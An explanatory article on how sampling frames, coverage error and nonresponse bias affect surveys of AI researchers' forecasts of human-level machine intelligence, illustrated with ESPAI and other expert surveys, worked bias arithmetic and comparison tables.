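# Sampling frames, nonresponse and representativeness in surveys of AI researchers

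## What the surveys ask and how the choice of respondents can distort the answer

Surveys of AI researchers are a common source of forecasts about when machines will be able to do everything people can. They ask either for the year by which this is as likely as not to have happened, or for the probability that it will happen within a set period, such as twenty years. The organisers then combine the replies into one forecast. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Donald Michie polled the participants of a lecture series at University College London in 1972, and most of them put human-level machine intelligence at least fifty years away. Other researchers surveyed attendees at a conference on artificial general intelligence in 2009. Since 2016, the larger surveys have gone to researchers who published at the leading machine-learning conferences.

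The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023 the organisers wrote only to people who had published at any of six venues, and about 15% of those they reached replied. Whether the results can fairly be described as what "AI researchers" think depends on who was on the list, who replied, and whether everyone else holds different views.

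### The question and the headline forecast

The surveys ask about high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2025 journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, defines it as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents had to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, consider what is feasible regardless of whether anyone adopts it, and assume that science continues without major negative disruption. This high bar excludes a machine that outperforms people at most jobs but not all, and one that equals them at greater cost.

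Earlier surveys often used easier definitions. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the report on the 2016 round, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) started from an older definition that required a machine only to carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. They pointed out that an easier definition should, other things being equal, produce earlier dates. Two surveys can therefore differ because of their wording as well as their respondents.

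In 2023 the organisers randomly assigned respondents to one of two forms of the HLMI question. Some received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave the number of years until each would apply. The others received three horizons (10, 20 and 40 years) and gave a probability for each. The organisers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, showing that person's probability of HLMI by any given year, and then averaged the curves of 1,714 respondents. The average curve reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. In the survey a year earlier, it had reached 50% in 2060.

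"A 50% chance by 2047" means that the respondents' probabilities for HLMI by 2047 average 50%. Some put the chance far higher and some far lower. The phrase is easy to misread as meaning that half of the respondents expect HLMI by that year.

### From the whole field to a finished questionnaire

Following one researcher through the 2023 survey shows where distortion can enter. She works on AI, so she belongs to the target population, the whole group whose opinion the survey is meant to describe. The organisers had no complete register of that group, so they built a sampling frame, a list of people to invite, from authors who had published in 2022 at any of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. That gave them about 21,800 names.

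Our researcher may already be missing from the list. She might work at a company that does not let her publish, or build robots and publish elsewhere, or have had no paper out that year. If people like her hold different views from the authors on the list, the survey has coverage error, the distortion that arises when the frame leaves out part of the target population. Reminders cannot correct this error, because they go only to people on the list.

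Survey organisers need an address for each researcher on their list of names. Grace and colleagues found one for 20,066 people, or 92%, but 1,607 of these addresses bounced or failed, which left 18,459 that worked. People lost at this stage never had the chance to decide whether to respond. They may still be an unusual group, for example if they have recently changed employer and let an old university address lapse. In that case, losing them has the same effect as leaving them out of the sampling frame.

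Only 3,270 people opened the survey, and 492 of them answered nothing. The remaining 2,778 respondents make up 15% of the 18,459 working addresses, which is the response rate, though there are other ways to count it. Everyone who received an invitation and answered nothing is a case of unit nonresponse. Much of it is probably harmless, caused by a full inbox, a deadline or a dislike of questionnaires. The worrying kind is self-selection, where people decide whether to take part for reasons connected with their opinions. A researcher who thinks human-level AI is close might find the subject urgent and take part, while one who thinks the whole topic is silly might delete the email.

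Respondents who start a survey can still skip a question or give up halfway, which is item nonresponse. There was little of it in 2023. About 2,650 of the 2,778 respondents finished, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it, excluding demographic, free-text and follow-up questions. Only 1,714 respondents gave usable HLMI forecasts, mostly because the organisers kept the questionnaire short by showing many questions to only a random subset of respondents. Because the subset was random, this makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

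The two large gaps, then, lie between the field and the list, and between the list and the people who chose to answer.

### When silence changes the result

Nonresponse bias is the gap between the respondents' answer and the answer that everyone invited would have given. For an average, it follows from simple arithmetic. Write *r* for the response rate, *R* for the respondents' mean and *N* for the mean that the nonrespondents would have given. The mean for everyone invited is *r* × *R* + (1 − *r*) × *N*. Subtracting this from *R* leaves

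**nonresponse bias = (1 − *r*) × (*R* − *N*)**

Jonaki Bose, of the US National Center for Education Statistics, gives the same formula and describes its two components as the amount of nonresponse and the difference between respondents and nonrespondents. The bias is the product of the two, so it is zero if either component is zero.

The formula suits these forecasts well if one holds the year fixed and looks at the probability. The averaged curve at 2047 is just the mean of the respondents' probabilities for 2047. (The headline year is not itself a mean of anybody's answers. It moves only because the curve moves.)

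In a hypothetical survey, an organiser invites 1,000 researchers and 200 reply, a response rate of 20%. The respondents' average probability of HLMI by some fixed year is 50%. If the 800 nonrespondents would also have averaged 50%, the bias is 0.8 × 0 = 0, and the low response rate only makes the estimate less precise. If they would have averaged 30%, the bias is 0.8 × 20 = 16 percentage points, because the average for everyone invited would have been 34%. If 800 had replied and the difference were still 20 points, the bias would be only 0.2 × 20 = 4 points.

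A larger survey does not reduce this bias. Suppose the organiser invites 10,000 people and receives 2,000 replies, with the same averages as before. The response rate is still 20% and the bias is still 16 points. Only the random error shrinks. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, the usual 95% margin falls from about 4 points either way with 200 replies to a little over 1 point with 2,000. The organiser now has a very precise estimate of 50% when the right figure is 34%. The same limit applies to the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, nearly four times as many as in 2022. Grace and colleagues note that the narrower confidence interval in 2023 reflects greater certainty about the average respondent's view, and that individual predictions had not converged. The interval also gives no information about the views of the roughly 15,700 people with working addresses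 who did not answer.

A higher response rate can increase bias if the additional respondents are unrepresentative. In the earlier example, 200 of 1,000 researchers replied, and those who didn't reply averaged 30%. Suppose reminders bring in 100 more researchers, all enthusiasts, who average 70%. The response rate rises from 20% to 30%, and the respondents' mean rises from 50% to about 57%. The mean for everyone invited is still 34%, so the bias grows from 16 points to almost 23. The response rate alone is a poor guide to quality because it determines only one of the two terms multiplied to get the bias. The other depends on the opinions of people who didn't reply.

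The US National Academies cite an example of such a difference from a national health survey, one component of which measured diabetes through eye photography. People who did not take part in that component were 59% more likely to report poor or fair health than respondents to the main survey. The investigators had other information about the people who were missing. An organiser who asks when HLMI will arrive usually has no information about nonrespondents' forecasts, because researchers' web pages don't list them.

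The same formula applies to the sampling frame if the share of the target population missing from the list replaces the nonresponse rate, and the mean of the people left out replaces the nonrespondents' mean. Both quantities are hard to find because, without a register of AI researchers, nobody can say exactly how many the list leaves out.

### Representative is not the same as accurate

A sample is representative here if its answers are close to those the target population would have given, so a claim of representativeness needs to name that population. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers based on surveys of the public about AI. Fourteen claimed representative samples, and the review found that the papers used the term inconsistently. Surveys of researchers have a similar problem. The report on the 2016 ESPAI describes its respondents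 as a "large, representative sample of AI experts", but later acknowledges that people who publish at two machine-learning conferences represent machine learning and not AI as a whole.

A survey can report a field's opinion perfectly even when the field is wrong. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. In their 2023 survey, one random subset of respondents answered a question about HLMI and another answered one about the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Occupations are made up of tasks, so it is hard to see how full automation could come long after HLMI. Yet the 50% date was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation, 69 years later. The organisers do not know why, but better sampling would not have closed the gap, because random assignment means that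 neither group should represent the field better than the other.

At least one of the forecasts is also already out of date. The 2023 survey asked when AI could do 39 specific tasks. A task counted as feasible once a well-resourced leading laboratory could get a system to do it within a year, if it chose to. One task was to take a list of problems that mathematicians had long failed to solve, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, and solve one of them "without more input from humans". (The Clay Mathematics Institute selected the seven Millennium problems in 2000, with a prize of $1 million for each.) The preprint on the survey, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), gives the respondents' 50% estimate for this task as 27 years, or about 2050.

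It took less than three years. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the result had passed a formal check in the proof language Lean. The set-up was close to the survey's wording. OpenAI launched the system on all the open Millennium problems, and the agents resolved this one after about 88 hours, according to an OpenAI passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison.

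A strict judge could still object that the result was not achieved "without more input from humans". The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026) reported that OpenAI's researchers passed key ideas between teams of agents. This seems a weak reason to deny that the milestone had been reached, or very nearly reached. A second Millennium problem was solved in November, with more human involvement. Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis while working with Anthropic's model Claude, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several Lean checkers.

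One early milestone is not enough to judge a whole survey, because a 50% date leaves an even chance that the event comes sooner. A fair score would need many milestones. But the case does show that a survey can represent its field well and still forecast badly. If everyone with a working address had answered the mathematics question and the estimate had still been 27 years, there would have been no nonresponse bias, yet the 50% date would still have been 24 years later than the event. An organiser who happened to reach only the few researchers expecting a quick solution would have had a better forecast but a worse picture of the field. Whether a sample represents the field has to be checked by comparing it with the people missing from it, because later breakthroughs only test the forecast.

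The table lists the first three rounds of ESPAI and the 2019 survey that Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*, which used a similar sampling frame. The 2019 survey asked about machines that could do every, or almost every, task that people can do now. This is an easier standard than HLMI, so its predicted date is not strictly comparable with the others.

| Survey | Sampling frame | Respondents | Year by which the forecast reaches 50% |
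|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | Authors at NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML in 2015 | 352 | 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Authors at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018 | 524 | 2060 (easier definition) |
| ESPAI 2022 | A random half of authors at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 | 738 | 2060 |
| ESPAI 2023 | Authors at six venues in 2022 | 2,778 | 2047 |

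## Building the list of people to invite

Nobody keeps a register of AI researchers, so organisers look for a public record that most researchers leave behind. Conference papers are the obvious choice because they include their authors' names and often their email addresses. Every round of ESPAI has used such a list. A person qualifies by having their name on a recent paper at one of the chosen venues, and most of the list's strengths and gaps come from this rule.

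### From papers to working addresses

For the 2023 round, the rule covered papers published in 2022 at six venues. The NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR conferences and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR) concentrate on machine learning. The AAAI and IJCAI conferences also take work on planning, logic and other parts of AI.

Researchers often publish at more than one venue in a year, so an organiser who combines several lists has to merge the duplicates. Otherwise, prolific authors would receive several invitations and might answer more than once. Grace and colleagues counted an average of 1.3 venues per person among those who opened the 2023 survey. If that average held for everyone on the list, the six venues' separate lists would have had about 28,000 entries for the roughly 21,800 people whose names the organisers collected.

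The organisers then looked for email addresses in the papers, in other AI publications and elsewhere. They found working addresses for 18,459 people, or 85% of the names, so they could not reach about 3,300 people who qualified. The number who never saw an invitation may be higher, because an old university account can keep accepting mail that nobody reads.

Before sending any invitations for AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the organisers put the addresses in random order. They took the first 1,003 and the next 1,003 as two pilot groups and offered payment to only one. Because the order was random, each group was a fair sample of the whole list, and the organisers could try out payment on a few people before writing to everyone else. This method required having the complete list before they started.

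### Two venues, then six

The earlier surveys drew their lists only from NeurIPS and ICML. For the 2019 survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* reports a list of 2,652 authors who had published at the 2018 meetings. The survey's organisers also had a second list of all 352 people who had answered ESPAI in 2016, to see whether they had changed their minds. This second list leaves out everyone who ignored the 2016 survey, so anything unusual about the people who answered it carries over.

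According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the organisers collected addresses for researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and randomly assigned half to ESPAI and half to a survey run by another team. They wrote to about 4,271 people for ESPAI.

Using only one half does not leave a gap in coverage, because people were assigned to the halves at random and neither half should lean towards early or late forecasts. However, with half as many replies, the margin of error is about 40% wider. An organiser might choose this design deliberately and put the saved resources into following up more thoroughly with fewer people.

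The way the organisers found addresses in 2022 is a more likely source of distortion. They used the conference papers, other public data and their records from the 2016 and 2019 surveys. Those records would have made it easier to reach people who had been publishing for some years than newcomers. The effect is probably small, but reusing old records can unintentionally make a list depart from its selection rule.

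The two-venue list also grew quickly. Doubling the 4,271 people contacted in 2022 gives about 8,500 reachable authors from the 2021 conferences, more than three times the 2,652 from 2018. Some of the difference may come from a more thorough search for addresses. Even so, the group of NeurIPS and ICML authors seems to have been much larger in 2022 than in 2019, and many of its members must have been new.

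The move to six venues in 2023 made it possible to check how much the choice of conferences matters. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 1,375 (42%) had not published at NeurIPS or ICML in the relevant year, so the old rule of inviting only authors from those two conferences would have missed them. Only 529 had published at both an old venue and a new one, so the old and new venues' authors only partly overlap.

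Yet the two groups gave very similar forecasts. Grace and colleagues found that the year in which the average curve for HLMI reaches 50% differed by about three months between the old venues and the new. For most of the specific tasks, the difference was under half a year. The largest difference, a little over six years, was for the full automation of labour, which was forecast to be more than ninety years away. This is good evidence that adding or dropping a neighbouring conference has little effect on the HLMI date, but it can't show what people who publish at none of the six would forecast.

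ESPAI ran again in 2024. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* says the respondents were, as before, researchers who had published at top AI venues. It also calls the round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which seems inconsistent with the 2,778 respondents it lists for 2023.

### Who is on an author list

Under this rule, every author gets one invitation, regardless of how many papers they wrote or what they contributed, so a doctoral student who was fourth author on one paper counts as much as a laboratory head with twenty papers. Machine-learning papers often have several authors, and students do much of the hands-on work, so the list includes many students and junior co-authors. It can also include people who would not describe themselves as AI researchers, such as a biologist who supplied the data for one paper.

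Whether to invite students depends on the survey's target population. They clearly belong in a survey of people who do AI research, though a newspaper reader who sees the phrase "AI experts" may picture professors and laboratory directors. If the survey claims to describe the field's leading figures, a list that includes students is far too wide, and the organiser should narrow it, for example by setting a minimum number of citations.

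Narrowing the list might not change the forecast much. Grace and colleagues divided some of the 2023 respondents into four groups by number of citations, and separately into four groups by time in the field. Neither citations nor time in the field had a significant effect on the HLMI forecast. This is weak evidence, because each group had only 36 to 65 members, and a test that small could easily miss a difference of several years.

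An author list is also slightly out of date. The 2023 survey went out that October to people who had published in 2022, so the list could include people who had since left the field, and it missed anyone whose first paper appeared in 2023. This lag matters because AI research changes quickly. ChatGPT was released during the gap, and anyone who took up AI research because of it was probably too late to be invited.

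### Who is missing

The most important group missing from a list of published authors is probably company staff who do not publish. Many engineers who build and train large models never write a conference paper, and companies may withhold results for commercial reasons. These staff may know more than anyone else about what the newest systems can do, but they may also have absorbed their employer's optimism. For either reason, their forecasts could differ from those of the listed authors.

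Some company researchers publish, so an author list includes part of the industry. But if the staff who publish hold different views from their colleagues who don't, the survey will miss this even when its industry and academic respondents agree. There is some reason to expect a difference, since a company has most to lose by publishing work on its newest models, and the staff who work on those models may therefore be less likely to appear on the list.

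One alternative is to survey a company's staff directly. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of employees of the AI company Anthropic and of US adults. 91% of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the US adults. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then.

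An employer has a nearly perfect list of its staff, so a staff survey can reach people who have never published. But these staff all work for a single company, some may not be researchers, and some presumably joined because they already expected rapid progress. The survey also compares them with the general public, not with conference authors, who might have given similar answers. If so, leaving the staff out of ESPAI would make little difference.

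The list also leaves out people who have left research, some of them for reasons related to the survey's questions. A researcher who becomes convinced that human-level AI is close might quit to start a company or work on policy, and one who decides the field has stalled might move to another science. A year or two later, neither is on the list, although both would have strong opinions to report.

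An author list drawn from machine-learning conferences is also likely to under-count specialists in robotics, computer vision and computational linguistics. These fields have their own conferences, although some of their researchers also publish at the six ESPAI venues. Robotics may be the most important gap for the HLMI forecast, because HLMI covers physical as well as mental work and robotics researchers know the most about getting machines to do physical work.

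The coverage error from these omissions, like nonresponse bias, equals the share of researchers missing from the list multiplied by the difference between their average answer and that of the researchers on it. The table gives this error in percentage points for a question about the probability of HLMI by a fixed year.

| Share of the target population missing | Averages differ by 10 points | Averages differ by 20 points | Averages differ by 40 points |
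|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 20 |

If the list leaves out only a tenth of the field, the result is fairly safe even when the missing people think very differently, but if it leaves out half, a moderate difference of opinion can make the result unreliable. The average curve in the 2023 survey rose by about 2 points a year between 2027 and 2047, so an error of 5 points would move the headline date by roughly two or three years. Errors can also cancel. If the missing company staff expect HLMI sooner than the people on the list do, and the missing roboticists expect it later, leaving out both groups may do less harm than leaving out one.

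The share of people missing from the list depends heavily on which population the survey is meant to describe. If "AI researchers" means everyone who designs, trains or tests AI systems for a living, an author list may leave out a large part of them. If it means people who published at six named venues in 2022, the list is missing only the 15% or so whom the organisers could not reach. An organiser can therefore remove most of the coverage error by claiming to describe a narrower population, though this makes the findings less newsworthy.

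### Other ways to draw a list

A survey can be limited to published authors in a single subfield. The 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey did this for natural language processing, the part of AI concerned with human language. Grace and colleagues describe its target population as researchers who had published at computational linguistics conferences, and report that 327 of these 6,323 people took part.

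A subfield has clearer borders than AI as a whole, and surveying one lets the organiser ask technical questions that outsiders could not answer. It also reaches specialists whom the ESPAI list may miss. However, their views may not represent those of AI researchers in general. Language researchers in 2022 worked in the area where AI was changing fastest, which could have made them more impressed by recent progress than other researchers, or more aware of its limits.

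A survey can also invite the members of a professional body. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which runs the conference of the same name, drew on its own community for its 2025 panel on the future of AI research. Members of such bodies usually keep their addresses up to date, and they can belong without having published recently, so a membership list may include company staff, teachers and retired researchers.

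A professional society's membership list covers only people who chose to join, and many researchers never do. If the society was founded decades before current methods became dominant, its list may include more people from older branches of AI than an author list would. Outsiders also usually need the society's cooperation to use the list, which makes the survey harder for others to repeat.

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, limited its 2025 survey of experts to one country and drew them from participants in AI conferences. Limiting the survey to one country suits an organiser who wants to compare experts with that country's public. Inviting participants instead of authors can also bring in speakers who don't write papers.

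A survey of US residents excludes researchers who live elsewhere, which could matter for questions about timing. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI, researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who had taken it in North America. A US survey would include researchers who studied in Asia and then moved to the US, but not those who stayed in Asia, and the two groups may not think alike.

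Organisers can also approach several groups at once. Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. If the groups give similar answers, the choice of list probably matters less than feared. If they differ, the organiser should report them separately, because an overall average would depend on how many people happened to be in each group, and a large group could hide the answers of a small group of specialists.

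Finally, organisers can decide for themselves who counts as an expert. AI Impacts' *FAQ* objects that O'Donovan and colleagues chose the population for their 2025 survey this way, and that the selection was not transparent. That survey was about 1.5 times the size of ESPAI 2023, which would mean roughly 4,250 people.

The criticism comes from a rival survey, and it may be a little harsh. The same FAQ says that O'Donovan and colleagues recruited people by methods similar to ESPAI's. Personal selection also has advantages. An organiser who knows the field can add people who no longer publish, or make sure that roboticists are on the list, which no mechanical rule based on six venues will do. Small forecasting panels often rely on invitations of this kind. But organisers tend to think of people they already know, and a reader can't tell whether that happened.

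AI Impacts argues that writing to every author it can contact is better than relying on less transparent judgments of expertise. This is broadly right, but the difference is one of degree, because ESPAI's organisers also made a judgment when they chose six venues and left out the main robotics conferences. They published that choice, so anyone can rebuild the list, object to it, or check what happens when it changes. This is also why the old and new venues could be compared.

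### Why an open link has no response rate

All of these methods produce a list before the survey begins, or at least a population that somebody could count. A link posted on social media or passed between mailing lists produces neither, so the organiser can't calculate a response rate. If 2,000 people answer, the rate would be 20% if the link reached 10,000 researchers and 1% if it reached 200,000, and the organiser has no idea which is closer.

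Counting clicks doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves out people who saw the link and scrolled past, whose nonresponse is the kind that matters. Without a list, the organiser also cannot send reminders to people who haven't answered or use public information to check whether they differ from the respondents.

With an open link, interest in the topic can also affect who hears about the survey, because people pass links to friends and colleagues, who often share their interests. AI Impacts mentions that a handful of people wrote to check that colleagues interested in AI safety had received an invitation to ESPAI. The 2023 survey used private links sent by email, so colleagues who were not on the list had no invitation to use. If the link had been open, the people who wrote could have forwarded it to everyone they knew.

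As a partial remedy, the organiser can ask respondents what they have published, keep only those who meet a stated standard, and count how many people in a public database meet it. If 500 qualified people answer and the database contains 10,000 such people, the survey has reached 5% of its target population. The Metasurvey's 327 out of 6,323, also about 5%, is the same kind of share. It would be a response rate only if all 6,323 people had received an invitation.

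Such a figure is still useful because it sets an upper limit on the share of the population that the answers can directly represent. But it doesn't distinguish people who never heard of the survey from people who heard of it and declined. An organiser who knows only the 5% figure can't tell which group makes up most of the missing 95%, and so whether to investigate where the link circulated or what put people off.

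## How the forecast changes when a different group is asked

Every sampling frame includes some kinds of researcher and leaves out others. This has little effect on the forecast if the groups agree, so a survey organiser needs to know how much they disagree. The best evidence comes from surveys that ask several groups the same question at about the same time, because then neither wording nor recent news can explain why their answers differ.

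### Venues and sectors within one survey

In ESPAI 2023, forecasts by respondents from the old and new venues differed by about three months for HLMI and six years for full automation of labour. The direction of these gaps is unclear because Grace and colleagues print both figures with a minus sign but don't say which group's date they subtracted from the other's.

The six-year difference between the two groups corresponds to only roughly 3 percentage points of probability, because the curve for full automation is nearly flat. The respondents' average probability takes 79 years to climb from 10% to 50%, or about half a point a year. Only 774 people gave usable answers to that question. If their individual probabilities had a standard deviation of 30 points, chance alone would typically put the two groups about 2 points apart.

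The other milestones show no more sign of a split. Of the 38 that Grace and colleagues list, the two groups' dates differ by more than a year for only three: full automation, beating professional testers at every Atari game (4.5 years) and telephone banking (1.3 years). One group gives the later date for 22 milestones and the other for 16, so neither is consistently earlier.

There is less evidence on how forecasts differ between company and university researchers. Grace and colleagues used public information to identify the sector (industry or academia), gender, region, citations and career stage of 369 randomly selected respondents. Most of these characteristics had no statistically significant association with HLMI forecasts. But they don't give separate HLMI dates for the two sectors, so readers can't tell how large a gap the test might have missed.

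Industry researchers seem slightly more hopeful than academics about what HLMI would mean for humanity, but no less worried about the worst case. The median industry respondent gave a 12.75% chance to an extremely good outcome and 30% to one that was good on balance, while the median academic gave 10% and 25%. Both gave 5% to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. All respondents had published at one of the six venues, so the comparison doesn't cover company staff who never publish.

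### Four groups in 2012 and 2013

Researchers at neighbouring conferences have similar training, so it would be surprising if they disagreed much. Müller and Bostrom chose groups that differed much more from each other. The first group had attended a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI. Most of them did no technical work, and many were critical of claims that progress would be easy. The second group had attended two conferences in Oxford in December 2012 on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. They also wrote to the members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers, and to the 100 most cited living authors in AI.

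Everyone received the same short questionnaire. It used the older, easier definition of HLMI, which required a machine only to match an ordinary person in most professions. It also asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of HLMI, which is labelled "superintelligence" in the table.

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI | Mean chance of an extremely bad outcome |
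|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy-of-AI attendees | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| AGI conference attendees | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
| 100 most cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |

The AGI attendees expected HLMI eight to ten years before the other groups did. But the Greek members gave an earlier year for a 10% chance, 2020 compared with the AGI attendees' 2022. With only 26 to 72 people in each group, a few different replies could have moved a median by several years.

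The AGI attendees and the most cited authors gave dates for HLMI that were a decade apart, but they disagreed much more about what would follow. The AGI attendees thought superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI was very likely, while the most cited authors thought the chance was no better than even. The AGI attendees also gave three times as high a probability to an extremely bad outcome. When asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, 46% of the AGI attendees and none of the most cited authors chose whole brain emulation, which means copying the workings of a brain into a computer.

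The survey also shows how pooling can hide a group difference. Müller and Bostrom's overall median was 2040, the same as the AGI attendees' median, although the medians of the other three groups all fell between 2048 and 2050. AGI attendees were 20% of the people invited but supplied 42% of the replies. The simple average of the four group medians is 2047.

Familiarity probably explains much of the difference in response rates. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences that the first two groups attended, and they point out that these people knew who was writing to them. Those two groups supplied two-thirds of all replies.

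### Other specialists, other answers

AI researchers had given very different answers before. Müller and Bostrom also report a vote taken at AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College that many prominent AI researchers attended. Asked when machines could first simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% of the 123 respondents chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". Three years later, 21 attendees at an AGI conference gave a 50% chance of AI doing Nobel-level research by 2045. The contrast is too large to dismiss, even though the questions differ and the second sample is tiny.

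Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, disputed the impression given by Müller and Bostrom's figures in an *MIT Technology Review* article titled *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. In 2016 he polled the Fellows of AAAI, senior researchers whom the society honours for their work, and 80 of 193 replied. When he asked when superintelligence would arrive, none chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

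The two surveys conflict less than that title suggests. Etzioni asked about superintelligence, which Müller and Bostrom treated as a later stage than HLMI. His "more than 25 years" option began in 2041, so someone who agreed with the most cited authors that HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 would also have chosen it. The option didn't distinguish Fellows who expected superintelligence in 2045 from those who expected it in 2245. The quarter of Fellows who chose "never" are a clearer sign of disagreement. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, only 4% of respondents said that HLMI would never reach a 50% chance, though others may have doubted that superintelligence would follow.

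For *Expert and Non-expert Opinion About Technological Unemployment* (2018), the computer scientist Toby Walsh surveyed about 200 AI researchers and 100 roboticists, using a definition of high-level machine intelligence like Müller and Bostrom's. The median year for a 50% chance of it was 2061 among the AI researchers and 2065 among the roboticists. The machine-learning authors surveyed in ESPAI 2016 also gave 2061, though for a harder definition.

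One worry about surveying a list of machine-learning authors is that it leaves out roboticists. In Walsh's survey, roboticists expected human-level AI four years later than other researchers did, a small gap in a forecast of more than forty years. Unless the two groups' views have diverged since then, adding roboticists to the ESPAI list would probably change the headline date very little.

In 2018, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed attendees at ICML, IJCAI and a conference on human-level AI for *Forecasting Transformative AI*, and again found a gap between AGI specialists and other researchers. They asked when AI would be able to do given shares of the tasks people are paid for. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do 90% of these tasks within 25 years, and 99% within 50. The differences between conferences were statistically significant for every forecast,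 and attendees at the human-level AI conference gave earlier dates with less uncertainty.

### Company staff, economists, policy researchers and forecasters

More recent surveys compare groups by where people work. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel known as LEAP. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, began surveying the panel in June 2025. It wanted the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult, so it recruited prominent people rather than trying to sample the whole field.

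The organisers found computer scientists through citation counts and top-rated papers at leading conferences. For company staff, they looked for people who had contributed to leading AI models or worked at heavily funded AI companies. They found economists through highly cited work on technology, an existing panel of US economists and AI conferences. They approached policy researchers through think tanks and similar bodies. Invitees could recommend others, which added 172 names.

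In the first three rounds, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 company staff, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. The organisers also recruited 60 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about world politics. About 1,400 members of the US public took part as well.

The four expert groups gave similar forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of groups on 68 forecasts, such as how much paid work AI would assist with by 2030. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference. If the groups had held identical views, chance would have produced about 20. Many of the forecasts concern the same question at different dates, so a difference between two groups on one forecast tends to recur on others, and the 12 extra differences may also be due to chance. The organisers conclude that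 economists were not noticeably more sceptical than the other groups and company staff were not noticeably more optimistic.

That conclusion needs some caution, because comparing groups this small can reveal only fairly large differences. If one person is picked at random from each group, the gap can be measured as the probability that the first gives the higher forecast minus the probability that the second does. With 76 people in each group, a standard test would detect a gap of 26 percentage points on this measure about four times in five. Experts and the public were that far apart on robotaxis. The median expert expected self-driving cars to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, and the median member of the public expected 12%. The test could easily miss a smaller gap between company staff and academics.

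"Company staff" is also a broad label, since only 20 of the 76 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Of the 1,640 industry names on the organisers' expanded list, 57 (about 3.5%) took part. The very high expectations that Sacher and colleagues found among Anthropic's staff could therefore be typical of the leading laboratories without showing up in LEAP's industry group.

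Superforecasters differed from the experts more often, though usually not by much. Murphy and colleagues found no significant difference on 69% of the forecasts. The superforecasters expected less progress on 26% and more on 4%. Some gaps were wide. The median superforecaster expected robotaxis to provide 8% of trips in 2030, less than half the experts' figure. For AI-discovered drugs, the median superforecaster expected 45% of sales from newly approved drugs in 2040, compared with the experts' 25%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the same overall pattern in a later round, at the end of 2025.

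By spring 2026 that pattern no longer held for some of the most important questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The superforecasters also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected. The institute's summary doesn't separate company staff from other experts on either question.

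In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed similar groups about the US economy. They recruited economists who publish or speak on AI and economists from leading economics departments. They also surveyed staff at the companies behind the leading models, policy researchers at US think tanks, superforecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected annual economic growth of 2.5%. Differences between groups were small compared with the disagreement within each group.

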